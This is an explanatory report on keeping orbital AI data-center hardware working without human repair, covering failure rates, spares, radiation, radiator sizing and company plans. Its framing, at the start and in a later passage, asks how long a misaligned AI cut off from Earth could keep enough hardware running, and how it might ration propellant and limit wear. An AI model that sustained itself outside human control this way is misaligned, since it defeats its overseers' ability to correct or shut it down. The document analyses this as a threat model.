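# Keeping AI computing hardware running in space without human maintenance

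## What an AI computer in space consists of, and what people do for such machines on Earth

An orbital data center is a satellite, or a group of satellites flying together, that carries the kind of computing hardware used in data centers on the ground and runs it on solar power. Most current proposals are for artificial intelligence, whose models need many specialized chips and a lot of electricity. SpaceX, Google, Blue Origin and several startups have such plans. By December 2026, Google and the startup Starcloud had each put a small test satellite into orbit, and the US regulator had approved a SpaceX constellation of up to one million satellites.

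AI hardware breaks down often. On Earth this matters little, because data centers have technicians and spare parts on site. In orbit, on the Moon or farther out, nobody can repair the machine, so its useful life depends on how fast its parts fail and how well the remaining parts can keep working without them.

A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, might one day run on such hardware with no help from Earth. Could it keep enough of the hardware working to remain capable, and for how long?

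### The parts of an AI cluster

An accelerator is a chip built for the large matrix multiplications that make up most of an AI model's computation, such as an Nvidia graphics processing unit (GPU) or a Google tensor processing unit (TPU). Several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the processor in the same sealed package. They hold the model's parameters and feed them to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Nobody can replace a single stack in the field, so a serious memory fault usually means losing the whole accelerator.

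Host processors, which are ordinary central processing units (CPUs), run the operating system, load data and start jobs on the accelerators. Solid-state drives store the model while the power is off. A large model does not fit on one accelerator, so a network joins many of them. The links are mostly copper within a rack and optical fiber between racks, with a small laser transceiver at each end of each fiber.

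Power converters step electricity down in stages from hundreds or thousands of volts to roughly one volt at the chip. At that voltage, an accelerator using 1 kilowatt draws about 1,000 amperes. Nearly all of that power turns into heat. In recent machines, pumps circulate a liquid that carries the heat from metal plates on the chips to a heat exchanger, and chillers or cooling towers then pass it to the outside air.

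On a satellite, solar panels and batteries replace the grid connection, and a radiator, which gives off heat as infrared light, replaces the cooling tower. Laser links between satellites replace the fibers between racks. The satellite also needs a flight computer, radios, thrusters, and wheels or other devices that keep the panels pointed at the Sun. None of these parts does any computing for the AI model, but the failure of certain parts stops the accelerators.

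### What technicians do

Software handles the first response to a fault. It detects that an accelerator has stopped responding or is returning errors, moves the job elsewhere, resets the device and tests it again. These steps fix many faults. Operators could carry out the same steps on a satellite by radio, or leave them to onboard software.

A technician has to fix the rest by hand, by reseating a board or cable that has worked loose, cleaning dust from an optical connector, or replacing a dead transceiver. If that does not help, the technician swaps the whole tray of accelerators for a spare and ships the faulty one back to the manufacturer. Technicians also swap out power supplies, fans, drives and pumps, often while the rest of the rack keeps running. They change coolant filters, top up the coolant, find leaks and replace the backup batteries. After some years, the operator usually replaces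 the entire generation of machines with a newer one.

Much of this work is quick and involves cheap parts. A failed connector can idle an accelerator worth tens of thousands of dollars, and a person can fix the connector in minutes. In space, the same fault idles the accelerator permanently unless the designers provided a second path.

### The places

Low Earth orbit covers altitudes up to about 2,000 km. A satellite there circles the planet in roughly an hour and a half to two hours. On most of these orbits, it spends about a third of that time in the Earth's shadow, running on batteries. The Earth's magnetic field blocks much of the radiation from farther away.

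A dawn-dusk orbit is a near-polar low Earth orbit that follows the line between day and night. Satellites on it cross the equator at about 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. local time (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*). The Earth's equatorial bulge turns the plane of the orbit by about one degree a day, which keeps it facing the Sun all year. At the altitudes planned for data centers, a satellite still passes briefly through shadow during part of the year, but it can use far smaller batteries. This orbit is the preferred one in most of the proposals.

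Geostationary orbit lies about 35,800 km above the equator. One orbit takes a day, so a satellite there stays above a fixed point on the ground. It is in sunlight nearly all the time, apart from a daily eclipse of up to about 70 minutes in the weeks around each equinox. It is also in the outer part of the radiation belts, where Earth's magnetic field traps energetic electrons.

The Moon is about 384,000 km away, and a radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to get there and back. Most of its surface has two weeks of daylight followed by two weeks of night. The Moon has no air, but heat can flow into the ground, and a machine can shelter beneath the surface. Deep space means everything beyond the Earth and the Moon. A spacecraft there is exposed to the full flux of cosmic rays. Sunlight weakens with the square of the distance from the Sun, and at the average distance of Mars it is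 43 percent as strong as it is near Earth.

### Failure, redundancy and decline

A failure rate is the number of failures per unit of running time. Manufacturers often quote its inverse, the mean time between failures. If the rate is constant, a part with a mean time between failures of *M* hours has a probability of 1 − e^(−8,766/*M*) of failing within a year, since a year has 8,766 hours. If *M* is 100,000 hours, a little over eleven years, the probability is 8.4 percent.

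Attrition, written *a*, is the yearly fraction of working hardware that fails and that nobody replaces. If *N*₀ accelerators work at the start, the number still working after *t* years is

N(t) = N₀(1 − a)^t

Half of them are gone after ln 2 / −ln(1 − *a*) years, which for small *a* is close to 0.69/*a*.

One worked example serves for all the comparisons that follow. The reference cluster has 1,000 accelerators, each drawing 1 kilowatt together with its share of host processors, network and cooling, so that the whole draws 1 megawatt. These are round numbers, and the newest accelerators draw more than this. Without repair the cluster shrinks as follows:

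| Attrition per year | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 990 | 951 | 904 | 818 | 69 years |
| 5% | 950 | 774 | 599 | 358 | 13.5 years |
| 10% | 900 | 590 | 349 | 122 | 6.6 years |
| 20% | 800 | 328 | 107 | 12 | 3.1 years |

How long a cluster lasts thus depends strongly on *a*. Judging by operators' logs from large clusters on Earth, *a* is several percent a year for accelerators. The formula also makes the simplifying assumptions that *a* is constant and that accelerators fail independently of one another. Real equipment tends to fail more often when new, because of manufacturing defects, and again when old, because of wear.

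Accelerators often do not fail independently, because many can depend on the same part. A single point of failure is a part whose loss stops everything that depends on it, such as the only pump in a cooling loop. Suppose the reference cluster is spread over many satellites, and each satellite has a 5 percent chance per year of losing a part it cannot run without. If the accelerators also fail at 5 percent a year, the expected number working after ten years is 1,000 × (0.95 × 0.95)^10, or 358 instead of 599. If all 1,000 are in one spacecraft, the average is the same, but there is a 60 percent chance of having about 599 working accelerators and a 40 percent chance of having none.

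Designers guard against failures with redundancy, which means carrying more of a part than the machine needs. For example, a cooling pump might have a 5 percent chance of failing each year. If the machine has two pumps and needs only one, cooling stops only when both have failed. On Earth a technician replaces the first failed pump within a day or so, and the chance that the second fails during that day is about one in 7,000. In orbit nobody replaces it. Each pump has a 40 percent chance of failing within ten years, so the chance of losing both in that time is 16 percent. That is better than the 40 percent risk with a single pump, but redundancy on Earth is effective mostly because someone replaces each part that fails.

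### What has flown and what has approval

The first satellite of this kind was Starcloud-1. Startup Pedia reported that it launched at the start of November 2025, the same week Google announced its own project. The satellite carried one Nvidia H100, a standard data-center GPU, and used it to run Google's small language model Gemma, according to Information Age.

When Google announced its project, Suncatcher, Via Satellite's *Google Targets In-Space Computing With ‘Project Suncatcher’ Moonshot* (2025) listed three engineering problems that Google considered unsolved: heat, high-bandwidth links to the ground, and reliability in orbit. The first prototype, built with the satellite company Planet, went up on a shared SpaceX launch on 1 October 2026. Google had loaded the Gemma 4 model before launch, and some weeks later the satellite sent down a haiku as it passed over Svalbard. It also returned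 a report on its onboard systems, which Google said were working as expected.

Business Today reports that the prototype has four TPUs and a 1-kilowatt power supply, enough to run one chip at a time for about 20 minutes, in sessions that operators must schedule around contacts with ground stations. Information Age instead reports that the satellite has to pause every 15 minutes while its radiators shed the built-up heat. Both can be true, since a small satellite can be short of both power and radiator area, but the two reports do not settle which limit comes first. Information Age also puts "dozens of TPUs" on each satellite, which is hard to reconcile with a 1-kilowatt supply, and gives the prototype's altitude as 800 km. SatNews' *Google Addresses Orbital Debris Risks for Project Suncatcher AI Constellation* (2026) makes clear that the other published figure, 650 km, is for the constellation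 Google hopes to build later.

Whichever limit applies, the flight will not run accelerators long enough to measure how often they fail. An orbit at 800 km takes about 100 minutes. Even with one 20-minute session on every orbit, the prototype would collect about 1,750 accelerator-hours in a year, a fifth of what a single chip running continuously on the ground collects. If accelerators failed at a rate of 10 percent per year of running, the chance of seeing even one failure would be around 2 percent. The flight can reveal more about cooling and radiation. Radiation reaches the chips whether or not they are running, and Google had already studied its effects with a proton beam on the ground. Business Today reports that two more satellites, with more power and laser links between them, are due in 2027.

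On 1 December 2026, Nvidia announced a much larger machine called Kyber Galaxy, a server rack for use in orbit that it designed with SpaceX. According to *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026), the rack holds 72 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs and 36 of its Vera CPUs in a third of the space of the version for Earth. Engadget's *NVIDIA's 'Kyber Galaxy' GPUs* gives 32 CPUs, but 36 matches the ground version that Nvidia adapted. Fourteen of these racks would hold enough GPUs to match the reference cluster's accelerator count. The rack has liquid-cooling loops, radiators that unfold in orbit, a way to recover from bit flips caused by radiation, and materials that give off little vapor in a vacuum. It also has no cables, one of the parts that technicians on Earth spend time reseating. None of the racks has flown, but Nvidia says the design will be ready for launch in 2027.

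SpaceX intends to put Kyber Galaxy into Starmind, its planned constellation of computing satellites. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radio links of US commercial satellites, authorized up to one million of them. About 16,000 satellites of all kinds are now working, according to Ziady's *US authorises SpaceX to deploy 1 million satellites for AI data centres*. Smith lists the deadlines in the FCC's order: one satellite by 25 November 2033, 10 percent of the total by the same date in 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. SpaceX plans to start sooner, and in its stock-market filing of May 2026 it gave 2028 as the earliest date for first deployments, according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*. Wall expects the first craft in 2027.

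In its approval, the FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan for satellites below 600 km, but the company must file a final plan before it deploys any above that altitude, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan* (2026). GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) reports that this condition applies to four of the six permitted altitude bands. The Russian article *Орбита не резиновая* (2026) places 998,240 satellites in four bands between 686 and 1,002 km. Together, these figures suggest that nearly the whole constellation still needs a second decision.

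SpaceX's application to the FCC said the satellites would run "with little operating or maintenance costs". Ziady quotes this line alongside the company's warning to investors that the technologies are "unproven". Maintenance costs are low partly because nobody can maintain the satellites in orbit. Failures instead lead to lost capacity or the expense of launching replacements. A fleet of one million that loses 10 percent of its satellites a year needs 100,000 new ones annually to keep its size. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports that SpaceX has also committed to checking satellites at a lower altitude before raising them, which should catch some of the units that fail when new.

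The license requires SpaceX to report twice a year how many satellites it has deployed and how many it has removed from operation, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026). Those reports could become the first public record of losses in a large fleet of AI satellites, though they would not include accelerators that fail in satellites that otherwise still work.

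## Three views on whether hardware in space can do without repair

The companies planning orbital data centers mostly accept that accelerators will fail and that nobody will repair them. They intend to fly spares and launch new satellites every few years. Skeptics doubt that this can work at a large scale or be profitable. Some spacecraft engineers, whose machines have to last, would instead start with slower, tougher hardware designed for robots to service.

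These answers partly address different questions. A company wants cheap computing for its customers and can keep buying satellites, whereas an AI cut off from Earth would have only the hardware already in space.

### Replace rather than repair

Google's engineers make the most direct case for replacement. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) point out that technicians now swap failed TPUs by hand, which is easy and cheap on Earth but "obviously impracticable in space". They write that the simplest answer is "redundant provisioning", which means launching more chips than the job needs.

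Google's design assumes a five-year mission. It uses ordinary TPUs behind shielding, and its engineers favor cooling without moving parts because that is more reliable. The computing is spread over many small satellites, with an example cluster of 81 flying within a kilometer of a central one. The engineers preferred this to a single large structure partly because people or robots would have to assemble the large structure in space. With small satellites, one failure also removes only about 1 percent of the cluster. Even so, the team lists reliability and repair in orbit among the problems that later test flights should address.

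Elon Musk made a bolder claim in February 2026, when SpaceX bought his AI company xAI. TechSpot quotes him as saying that a million tons of satellites a year, with 100 kilowatts of computing per ton, would add 100 gigawatts of capacity annually "with no ongoing operational or maintenance needs". The arithmetic is correct for the capacity launched, but some of that capacity will fail. Suppose each satellite serves for five years and 9 percent of its accelerators fail each year. The fleet's working capacity would then level off at about 400 gigawatts, after which all 100 gigawatts launched each year would replace failed and retired hardware.

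SpaceX's plans leave little room for repair. In the technical attachment to its FCC application, SpaceX stated that its satellites "do not conduct proximity operations", the FCC's term for deliberately flying close to another spacecraft. A servicing craft would have to do that, so SpaceX would probably have to change its plan to allow repair visits. The satellites have redundant propulsion, but SpaceX says this is to avoid stranding dead satellites in working orbits, and extra thrusters can't make up for a failed accelerator.

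In March 2026 Nvidia announced the Space-1 Vera Rubin Module, a GPU platform meant specifically for space. Starcloud has a long-term design in which modules of about 40 megawatts dock with a central spine and share a large solar array. The docking ports could in principle let a spacecraft replace a worn-out module, but each module would hold as much computing as 40 reference clusters, and its replacement would still have to come from Earth.

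The best argument for short-lived satellites is that their chips go out of date anyway. It comes from *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), by Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the consequences of advanced AI. New chips deliver five to ten times the performance per watt every few years, so an operator would want to replace a five-year-old satellite even if everything on it still worked, and paying to make it last longer would be a waste.

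The choice of solar cells follows the same logic. Ordinary silicon cells of the kind on SpaceX's Starlink satellites cost roughly $0.20 to $0.50 per watt, against $50 to $100 for cells designed to last 15 years or more in space. Forethought assumes that the silicon cells lose 8 percent of their output a year. An array of them is still far cheaper, even though it has to start out 52 percent oversized to supply enough power after five years.

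### What the dead chips cost

Forethought compared the cost of one gigawatt of AI computing over five years in three settings on the ground and three in orbit:

| Setting | Launch price per kg | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | – | $37.6 billion |
| Ground, off-grid with solar and batteries | – | $42.5 billion |
| Ground, off-grid with solar and gas | – | $36.8 billion |
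| Orbit, conservative | $250 | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, median | $100 | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, optimistic | $50 | $30.3 billion |

In the median case, computing in orbit thus costs the same as on the ground if launch costs about $100 per kilogram and engineers make the hardware 17 percent lighter. Launch cost about $1,500 per kilogram when Forethought wrote. Forethought estimated that SpaceX's Starship rocket would bring this down to $93 if each booster and upper stage flew ten times, and to $51 if each flew 25 times. No upper stage had yet flown twice. SpaceX likewise told investors in its stock-market prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that AI satellites at scale "need full Starship reusability to be economically compelling".

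The computing equipment costs $25.6 billion in every row of the table. In the median orbital case, launch, solar panels, radiators and everything else cost another $9.4 billion. This includes a 38 percent surcharge that Forethought adds to launch and all hardware other than chips, because the panels and radiators that serve a chip sit idle once it fails. At a failure rate of 9 percent a year, about 38 percent of accelerators have failed after five years (1 − 0.91^5).

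How much extra capacity an operator needs depends on what it has promised its customers. It would have to launch about 25 percent more than a gigawatt at the start to supply an average of one gigawatt over the five years, or 60 percent more to still have a full gigawatt running on the last day.

Forethought adds no cost for the dead chips themselves, because an operator on the ground also has to buy replacements. That is fair only if chips fail equally often in orbit and on the ground. The 9 percent failure rate is essentially one that Meta observed on the ground, and the model leaves out chips lost to radiation. If the rate on the ground stays at 9 percent and each lost accelerator costs its share of the original equipment, a rate of about 11 percent in orbit would eliminate the median case's $1.8 billion advantage over the cheapest option on the ground. Cheap launches would help little,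 since most of the extra expense is for chips. Forethought says the failure rate in orbit is unknown and could be much worse than the estimate.

Google's calculation is more optimistic about future launch prices. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that they could fall to $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s. Launching a satellite like the current Starlink model would then cost about $810 a year per kilowatt of its power, spread over five years. That is within the $570 to $3,000 that US data centers pay for a kilowatt-year of electricity. The $810 covers only launch and assumes that everything works for the full five years. If 9 percent of accelerators failed each year, the cost would rise to about $1,000 a year per kilowatt in use, still within that range.

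### The case against large installations

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which assesses new technologies for Congress, reports in *Data Centers in Space* (2026) that the basic systems for power, cooling and communication are mature but unproven at the size a large data center needs. The solar arrays would be larger than any yet assembled in space. Protection against radiation may be expensive or may slow the computing down. Servicing by other satellites could help, but GAO calls this capability "underdeveloped". GAO says operators might therefore retire data center satellites more often than other satellites, adding to space debris or to the risks from re-entry.

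The companies, too, plan on frequent retirement. They treat it as an ordinary business expense, whereas GAO is concerned with the burden on everyone else who uses the same orbits. GAO gives no failure rates or costs, so its assessment supports only the claim that the replacement strategy is untested.

The Next Web objects more sharply on economic grounds: operators on Earth swap racks continuously as new chip designs arrive every two or three years, while every replacement in orbit takes a launch, a docking or a robotic mission. Chips hardened against radiation are several generations behind commercial ones. Triple modular redundancy, in which three systems run the same calculation and the majority answer is used, also protects against errors, but it triples the hardware. At Forethought's prices, that would raise the cost of computing equipment from $25.6 billion to about $77 billion per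 gigawatt, and no plausible launch price could make up for the increase. Google's engineers instead rely on error-correcting memory. They expect the remaining rate of errors to be acceptable for running a trained model but leave open whether it is acceptable for training one.

The skeptics' case is stronger when the problems are combined, because each remedy adds mass to the launch. Forethought calculated that if radiators never improved on the 1990s design used on the International Space Station, this would add about $3.5 billion per gigawatt, even at a launch price of $100 per kilogram. The median orbital case would then cost $38.5 billion, making it more expensive than two of the three options on the ground. A slightly higher failure rate than expected would raise the cost further.

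Failures also affect the network. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) considers a fleet of 8,000 satellites, each about as powerful as one rack on the ground. Each satellite has laser links to only four or six neighbors, so messages between distant satellites pass through the ones in between. When a satellite fails, the rest have to take over its work and route traffic around it. This matters less for inference, the running of a trained model, because each request is largely independent of the others, than for training, which keeps thousands of accelerators constantly exchanging data.

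Van Berkel concludes that inference in orbit may be feasible, but that training the largest models there is unlikely to be competitive, mainly because bandwidth between satellites is limited. He largely agrees with the companies on repair, since he too assumes that satellites will last about five years and rejects hardened accelerators as too costly.

In its warning to investors about unproven technologies, SpaceX also said that its orbital data centers may not become commercially viable, according to Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). This is weak evidence for the skeptics, because US law requires a company to list such risks before it sells shares, and listing them also protects it from lawsuits.

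### Building the machine to last

Engineers who design for long missions first consider how long a machine has to run. Frank Cepollina of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center was an early advocate of repair in orbit. In the 1970s he led work on a standard spacecraft whose power, pointing and data systems sat in separate boxes that a space shuttle crew could replace. The Solar Maximum Mission, a satellite for observing the Sun, had this design, and astronauts replaced its failed pointing system in 1984. Cepollina later led the engineering for the Hubble Space Telescope's servicing missions.

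An AI computer built on the same principles would use hardened chips, run them below their limits, and have parts that a robot could grip and swap. Van Berkel reports that SpaceX's Starlink communication satellites already use hardened versions of two commercial chips, a microcontroller and a programmable processor. But he rules out hardening for accelerators because it is expensive, reduces performance and is available only in older generations of chip.

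That objection concerns the price of computing today, and the comparison can change over decades. Suppose, for illustration, that a hardened accelerator has a tenth of the speed of a commercial one and fails at 1 percent a year instead of 9. Two fleets with equal numbers of accelerators would do about the same total amount of computing before all their accelerators failed. The commercial fleet would do more computing each year for the first 27 years, and the hardened fleet would do more after that. Hardening would therefore suit an owner who cares about what is still running in the 2050s, but few customers care about that. Hardening also doesn't prevent cracked solder or worn-out pumps, so a 1 percent failure rate may be unachievable.

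Running chips at lower voltage and temperature slows several kinds of wear, but the machine then does less computing for its mass. A cooler radiator also needs more area to shed the same amount of heat.

Robots can replace only what they have spares for. To keep 1,000 accelerators working for 20 years with 9 percent failing annually, the reference cluster would need about 1,900 spares. If all 2,900 accelerators ran from the beginning, only about 440 would still work at the end. Holding spares in reserve therefore keeps many more accelerators working in the later years, provided that the spares do not deteriorate in storage. A simple electrical switch could bring them into use without a robot, but only if each spare already has its own connections for power, cooling and data. A robot could also salvage good parts from broken machines, but its own joints, motors and cameras could fail.

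The companies have little reason to build such a machine, because an operator that wants new chips after five years gains nothing from hardware that lasts for thirty.

### A replenished fleet and a cut-off fleet

The replacement strategy depends on factories, rockets and launch sites on Earth. To keep 1,000 accelerators running in the reference cluster, an operator that loses 9 percent of them a year and retires its satellites after five years has to launch about 250 new accelerators annually. About 94 replace failed accelerators, and the rest replace working ones on retired satellites.

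The table shows what happens when those launches stop. In the middle column, the satellites keep working past their planned retirement and only the accelerators fail. In the right-hand column, every satellite stops working at five years old, for example because it has run out of propellant or an essential part has worn out. In both cases, the cluster starts with an even mix of satellite ages.

| Years since last launch | Working accelerators if satellites outlast their planned life | Working accelerators if satellites stop at five years |
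|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 910 | 761 |
| 3 | 754 | 345 |
| 5 | 624 | 0 |
| 10 | 389 | 0 |
| 20 | 152 | 0 |

A real fleet would probably fall between the two columns. An AI in control of the satellites would not retire any that still worked, and it could ration propellant or turn off accelerators to reduce wear. But a company that plans for five years does not need to find out whether its pumps, batteries and thrusters would last for ten. According to Forethought, a satellite that loses 38 percent of its accelerators over five years can still be a commercial success.

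The argument from obsolescence also no longer holds once supply ends. An old accelerator has little value to a company that can buy a better one, but it is worth running until it fails if no better ones are coming. An operator that discovers a bad connector in its first thousand satellites can change the design of the next thousand, while a system cut off from supply has no next batch in which to correct the mistake.

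Profitable orbital data centers would therefore show that launch is cheap and that enough hardware survives for a few years, but not that the hardware can last for decades. A commercial failure would not show that it can't, since satellites that lose money can still run for a long time. Commercial success does, however, determine how much hardware is in space at the time of any cut-off.

### The facts in dispute

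The disagreements come down to questions that physics, test results and operating records can at least partly answer:

- How much radiator does each kilowatt of computing need, and can the cooling system run for years without attention?
- How much radiation reaches the chips in each orbit, on the Moon and in deep space, and how much of it can shielding stop?
- Can software catch the resulting errors without using up much of the computing power?
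- How long do commercial chips survive the accumulated damage, and how much speed do hardened chips give up?
- How many accelerators fail each year for reasons unrelated to radiation, and does the rate rise with age?
- Do the spacecraft that have run for decades owe this to features that an AI cluster could share?
- How quickly do solar panels and batteries decline, and could a nuclear reactor outlast them?
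- How often do debris and micrometeoroids disable a satellite, and how would that change in a much more crowded orbit?
- What have robots repaired in space so far, and how much did they depend on people to guide them?
- Would a site on or under the Moon's surface be easier to cool, protect and maintain?
- How many working accelerators would a misaligned AI need in order to remain capable?

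## Getting rid of heat in a vacuum

Data centers on Earth pass their heat to moving air or water. A spacecraft is surrounded by neither, so unless it vents coolant, it can lose heat only as infrared light. The reference cluster has to radiate its full 1 megawatt of heat for as long as it runs.

According to Information Age, a TPU gives off more than 100,000 watts of heat per square meter, while a radiator sheds about 300. Each square centimeter of chip therefore needs over 300 square centimeters of radiator, and the satellite has to carry the heat from the chip to the radiator.

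### From the chip to the radiator

Heat flows only toward cooler places, so each step of the journey costs some temperature. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, adds up the steps:

T(chip) = T(radiator) + ΔT(package) + ΔT(cold plate) + ΔT(coolant) + ΔT(panel)

Heat from the chip crosses the chip's package and enters a cold plate, a metal block with channels for liquid. The liquid carries the heat to the radiator, where it spreads from the coolant tubes through the panel to the surface. The temperature drops at each of these four steps. If the drops were 8, 7, 5 and 5 °C, for example, a chip at 85 °C could have a radiator surface at 60 °C. A total drop of 25 °C is optimistic. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) mentions it only as speculation about what a more complex and heavier cooling system might achieve.

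Sources differ on how hot the chip may get. Forethought reports that GPUs start to slow down at 83 to 85 °C, whereas *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference* gives 105 °C as the specified limit for most of them. Van Berkel quotes Elon Musk as saying that GPUs are designed for 370 K (97 °C), then uses the same figure for the radiator, which leaves no allowance for temperature drops between the chip and the radiator. With today's accelerators, 60 °C is close to the highest practical radiator temperature.

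A GPU's memory can reach its temperature limit before the processor does. Mugdho, Hasan and Wang (2026), in *Space-CIM*, simulated a GPU similar to Nvidia's A100, which normally draws 400 watts, with a radiator that could reject only 200 watts at 85 °C. Even when the GPU stayed within that limit, a hot spot formed on the processor and overheated the memory stacks beside it. The GPU had to run at less than half its normal clock speed to keep the processor below 95 °C and the memory below 85 °C. Hot memory also has to refresh its contents more often, which leaves only about 73 percent of its bandwidth usable at 85 °C. The simulated radiator sheds just 100 watts per square meter, far less than a good surface emits at 85 °C, so a real satellite could have more cooling. But a bigger radiator would not remove the hot spot, which comes from uneven heating inside the package.

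### Heat pipes and pumped loops

A heat pipe is a sealed metal tube with a wick along its inner wall and a little fluid inside. The fluid evaporates at the hot end, the vapor condenses at the cold end, and the wick draws the liquid back. A vapor chamber is a flat heat pipe. Neither has a pump or needs electricity. Communications satellites have used heat pipes for decades, but a single pipe carries a limited amount of heat over a few meters.

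Google's Suncatcher prototype moves heat through thermal paste or a similar filler, then through aluminum and copper heat pipes to radiators, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Google's strangest data center experiment is finally leaving Earth*. Information Age reports that the satellite also has pumped loops, but no other report confirms this. WXXI News' *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Google's orbital AI data center test packs four TPUs* both attribute the 15-minute limit on the satellite's computing sessions to heat.

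In those 15 minutes, the satellite itself can store much of the heat. Hardware drawing one kilowatt releases 900 kilojoules of heat in that time, enough to warm 50 kg of aluminum by 20 °C.

A pumped loop can move far more heat over longer distances. The required flow is the heat load divided by the product of the coolant's specific heat and its temperature rise. To carry 1 megawatt with a 10 °C rise, a loop must pump about 24 kg of water per second. If the pressure drop through the pipes is two atmospheres and the pump is 50 percent efficient, pumping takes about 10 kilowatts. Halving the temperature rise would let the radiator run slightly hotter, but it would double the flow and roughly quadruple the pressure drop, so the pump would need nearly 80 kilowatts.

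In a two-phase loop, the coolant boils at the chips and condenses in the radiator. Boiling absorbs a lot of heat, so the loop needs much less flow than one whose coolant stays liquid, but it is more complex and harder to keep stable.

### How large the radiator has to be

The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power *P* that a surface emits:

P = εσAT⁴

Here *A* is the area, *T* is the temperature in kelvins, and σ is a constant equal to 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity ε is the fraction of the theoretical maximum that a real surface emits, and good white paints reach about 0.9. At that emissivity, one face of a panel emits 376 watts per square meter at 20 °C, 627 at 60 °C and 838 at 85 °C. At 60 °C the reference cluster needs about 1,600 m² of emitting surface, or 800 m² of panel if both faces radiate.

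The panel also absorbs heat. Direct sunlight brings 1,361 watts per square meter, of which fresh white paint absorbs about 9 percent. Turning the panel edge-on to the Sun avoids nearly all of this. Earth's infrared glow, about 240 watts per square meter at the top of the atmosphere, is harder to avoid. At an altitude of 650 km, a panel standing upright relative to the ground receives about a quarter of that on each face. White paint doesn't help, because a surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well. Together, the two faces absorb about 104 watts per square meter of panel. Sunlight reflected from Earth adds only a few watts, because the ground below a dawn-dusk orbit is dimly lit.

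The table shows how much two-sided panel the reference cluster needs.

| Panel temperature | No absorbed heat | Edge-on to the Sun | One face toward the Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 1,330 m² | 1,560 m² | 1,920 m² |
| 40 °C | 1,020 m² | 1,150 m² | 1,340 m² |
| 60 °C | 800 m² | 870 m² | 980 m² |
| 85 °C | 600 m² | 640 m² | 690 m² |

Forethought's formula multiplies Earth's infrared by the paint's low absorption of sunlight instead of its high emissivity. Correcting this lowers the net heat rejection from 633 to about 585 watts per square meter at 20 °C, and from 866 to about 818 at 40 °C.

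SpaceX's published design for a satellite called AI1 fits these numbers. Quartz (2026) reports that it is meant to sustain 120 kilowatts of computing and reach 150 at peak, and Tom's Hardware reports up to 110 m² of radiator. If both faces radiate and the panels stay edge-on to the Sun, they would run at about 56 °C at average load and 74 °C at peak. The 110 m² probably counts only one face of each panel, because if it counted both, the panels would have to exceed 100 °C even at average load, which is too hot for the chips. The reference cluster would fill about eight such satellites, with about 920 m² of panel in total.

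Turyshev's estimate is larger, at 2,500 m² of radiator for 1 megawatt of computing at 77 °C. He adds 25 percent to the heat load for power conversion, pumps and other equipment, assumes that other parts of the spacecraft block some of the radiator's view, and allows for more absorbed heat. He also counts emitting surface rather than panel area, so 1,250 m² of panel would be enough if both faces radiated equally well.

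The satellite's layout matters as well as the radiator's area. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) lists solar arrays, antennas and instruments among the things that can block a radiator's view of space. It recommends that software schedule work based on how much heat the satellite will be able to shed in the coming minutes, as well as how hot it already is.

### Mass, and what has flown

The International Space Station's cooling system rejects about 70 kilowatts of heat from 422 m² of radiator, according to Tom's Hardware, which credits the analysis firm SemiAnalysis. That is about 166 watts per square meter. Forethought says the system rejects about 13 watts per kilogram and estimates 175 to 360 watts per kilogram for future radiators, or about 160 to 340 after the correction for Earth's infrared radiation.

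Forethought originally estimated that new radiator panels would reject 13 to 28 times as much heat per kilogram as the station's, with two changes contributing about equally. The new panels would reject four to five times as much heat per square meter, mostly because they would run warmer than a system that has to keep a crew comfortable. This gain follows from the Stefan–Boltzmann law. They would also weigh only 2.4 to 3.6 kg per square meter including plumbing, against about 13 kg for the station's. The weight saving depends on thin carbon-fiber panels that nobody has flown at this scale. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center has tested carbon panels on the ground, and Forethought estimates that they would reject about 90 watts per kilogram as part of a complete system.

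| Radiator | Watts per kg | Mass for 1 megawatt | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space station | 13 | 77 metric tons | In use |
| Turyshev | 100 | 10 metric tons | Calculation |
| Forethought, 20 °C, corrected | 160 | 6 metric tons | Calculation |
| Forethought, 40 °C, corrected | 340 | 3 metric tons | Calculation |

*Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (Bargatin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an even lighter radiator. The design hangs thousands of 2-kilowatt computers along a cable, each with a pumped water loop and a radiator of graphite and thin aluminum tubes. Each radiator measures 2 by 3 meters and weighs about 5 kg, so it sheds about 400 watts per kilogram and weighs less than 1 kg per square meter. Turyshev gives a range of 2 to 10 kg per square meter for a radiator with its supporting structure and puncture protection, so the 5 kg figure probably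 excludes some of that mass.

Starlink, with more than 10,000 satellites, is the largest fleet with comparable heat loads. Van Berkel calculates that the current model, with about 40 kilowatts of solar power, would need 19 m² of two-sided radiator at 97 °C. Photographs suggest that the actual radiators are two to three times smaller. He proposes that the solar cells may be less efficient than he assumed, that some of the power charges batteries, or that fins increase the radiating surface. Less efficient cells could account for most of the gap, because he assumed 400 watts per square meter of solar panel, while the specifications Forethought gives for the next Starlink model imply about 196. Starlink therefore demonstrates cooling on thousands of satellites, but at no more than some tens of kilowatts each, and doesn't show that lightweight radiators work at a megawatt.

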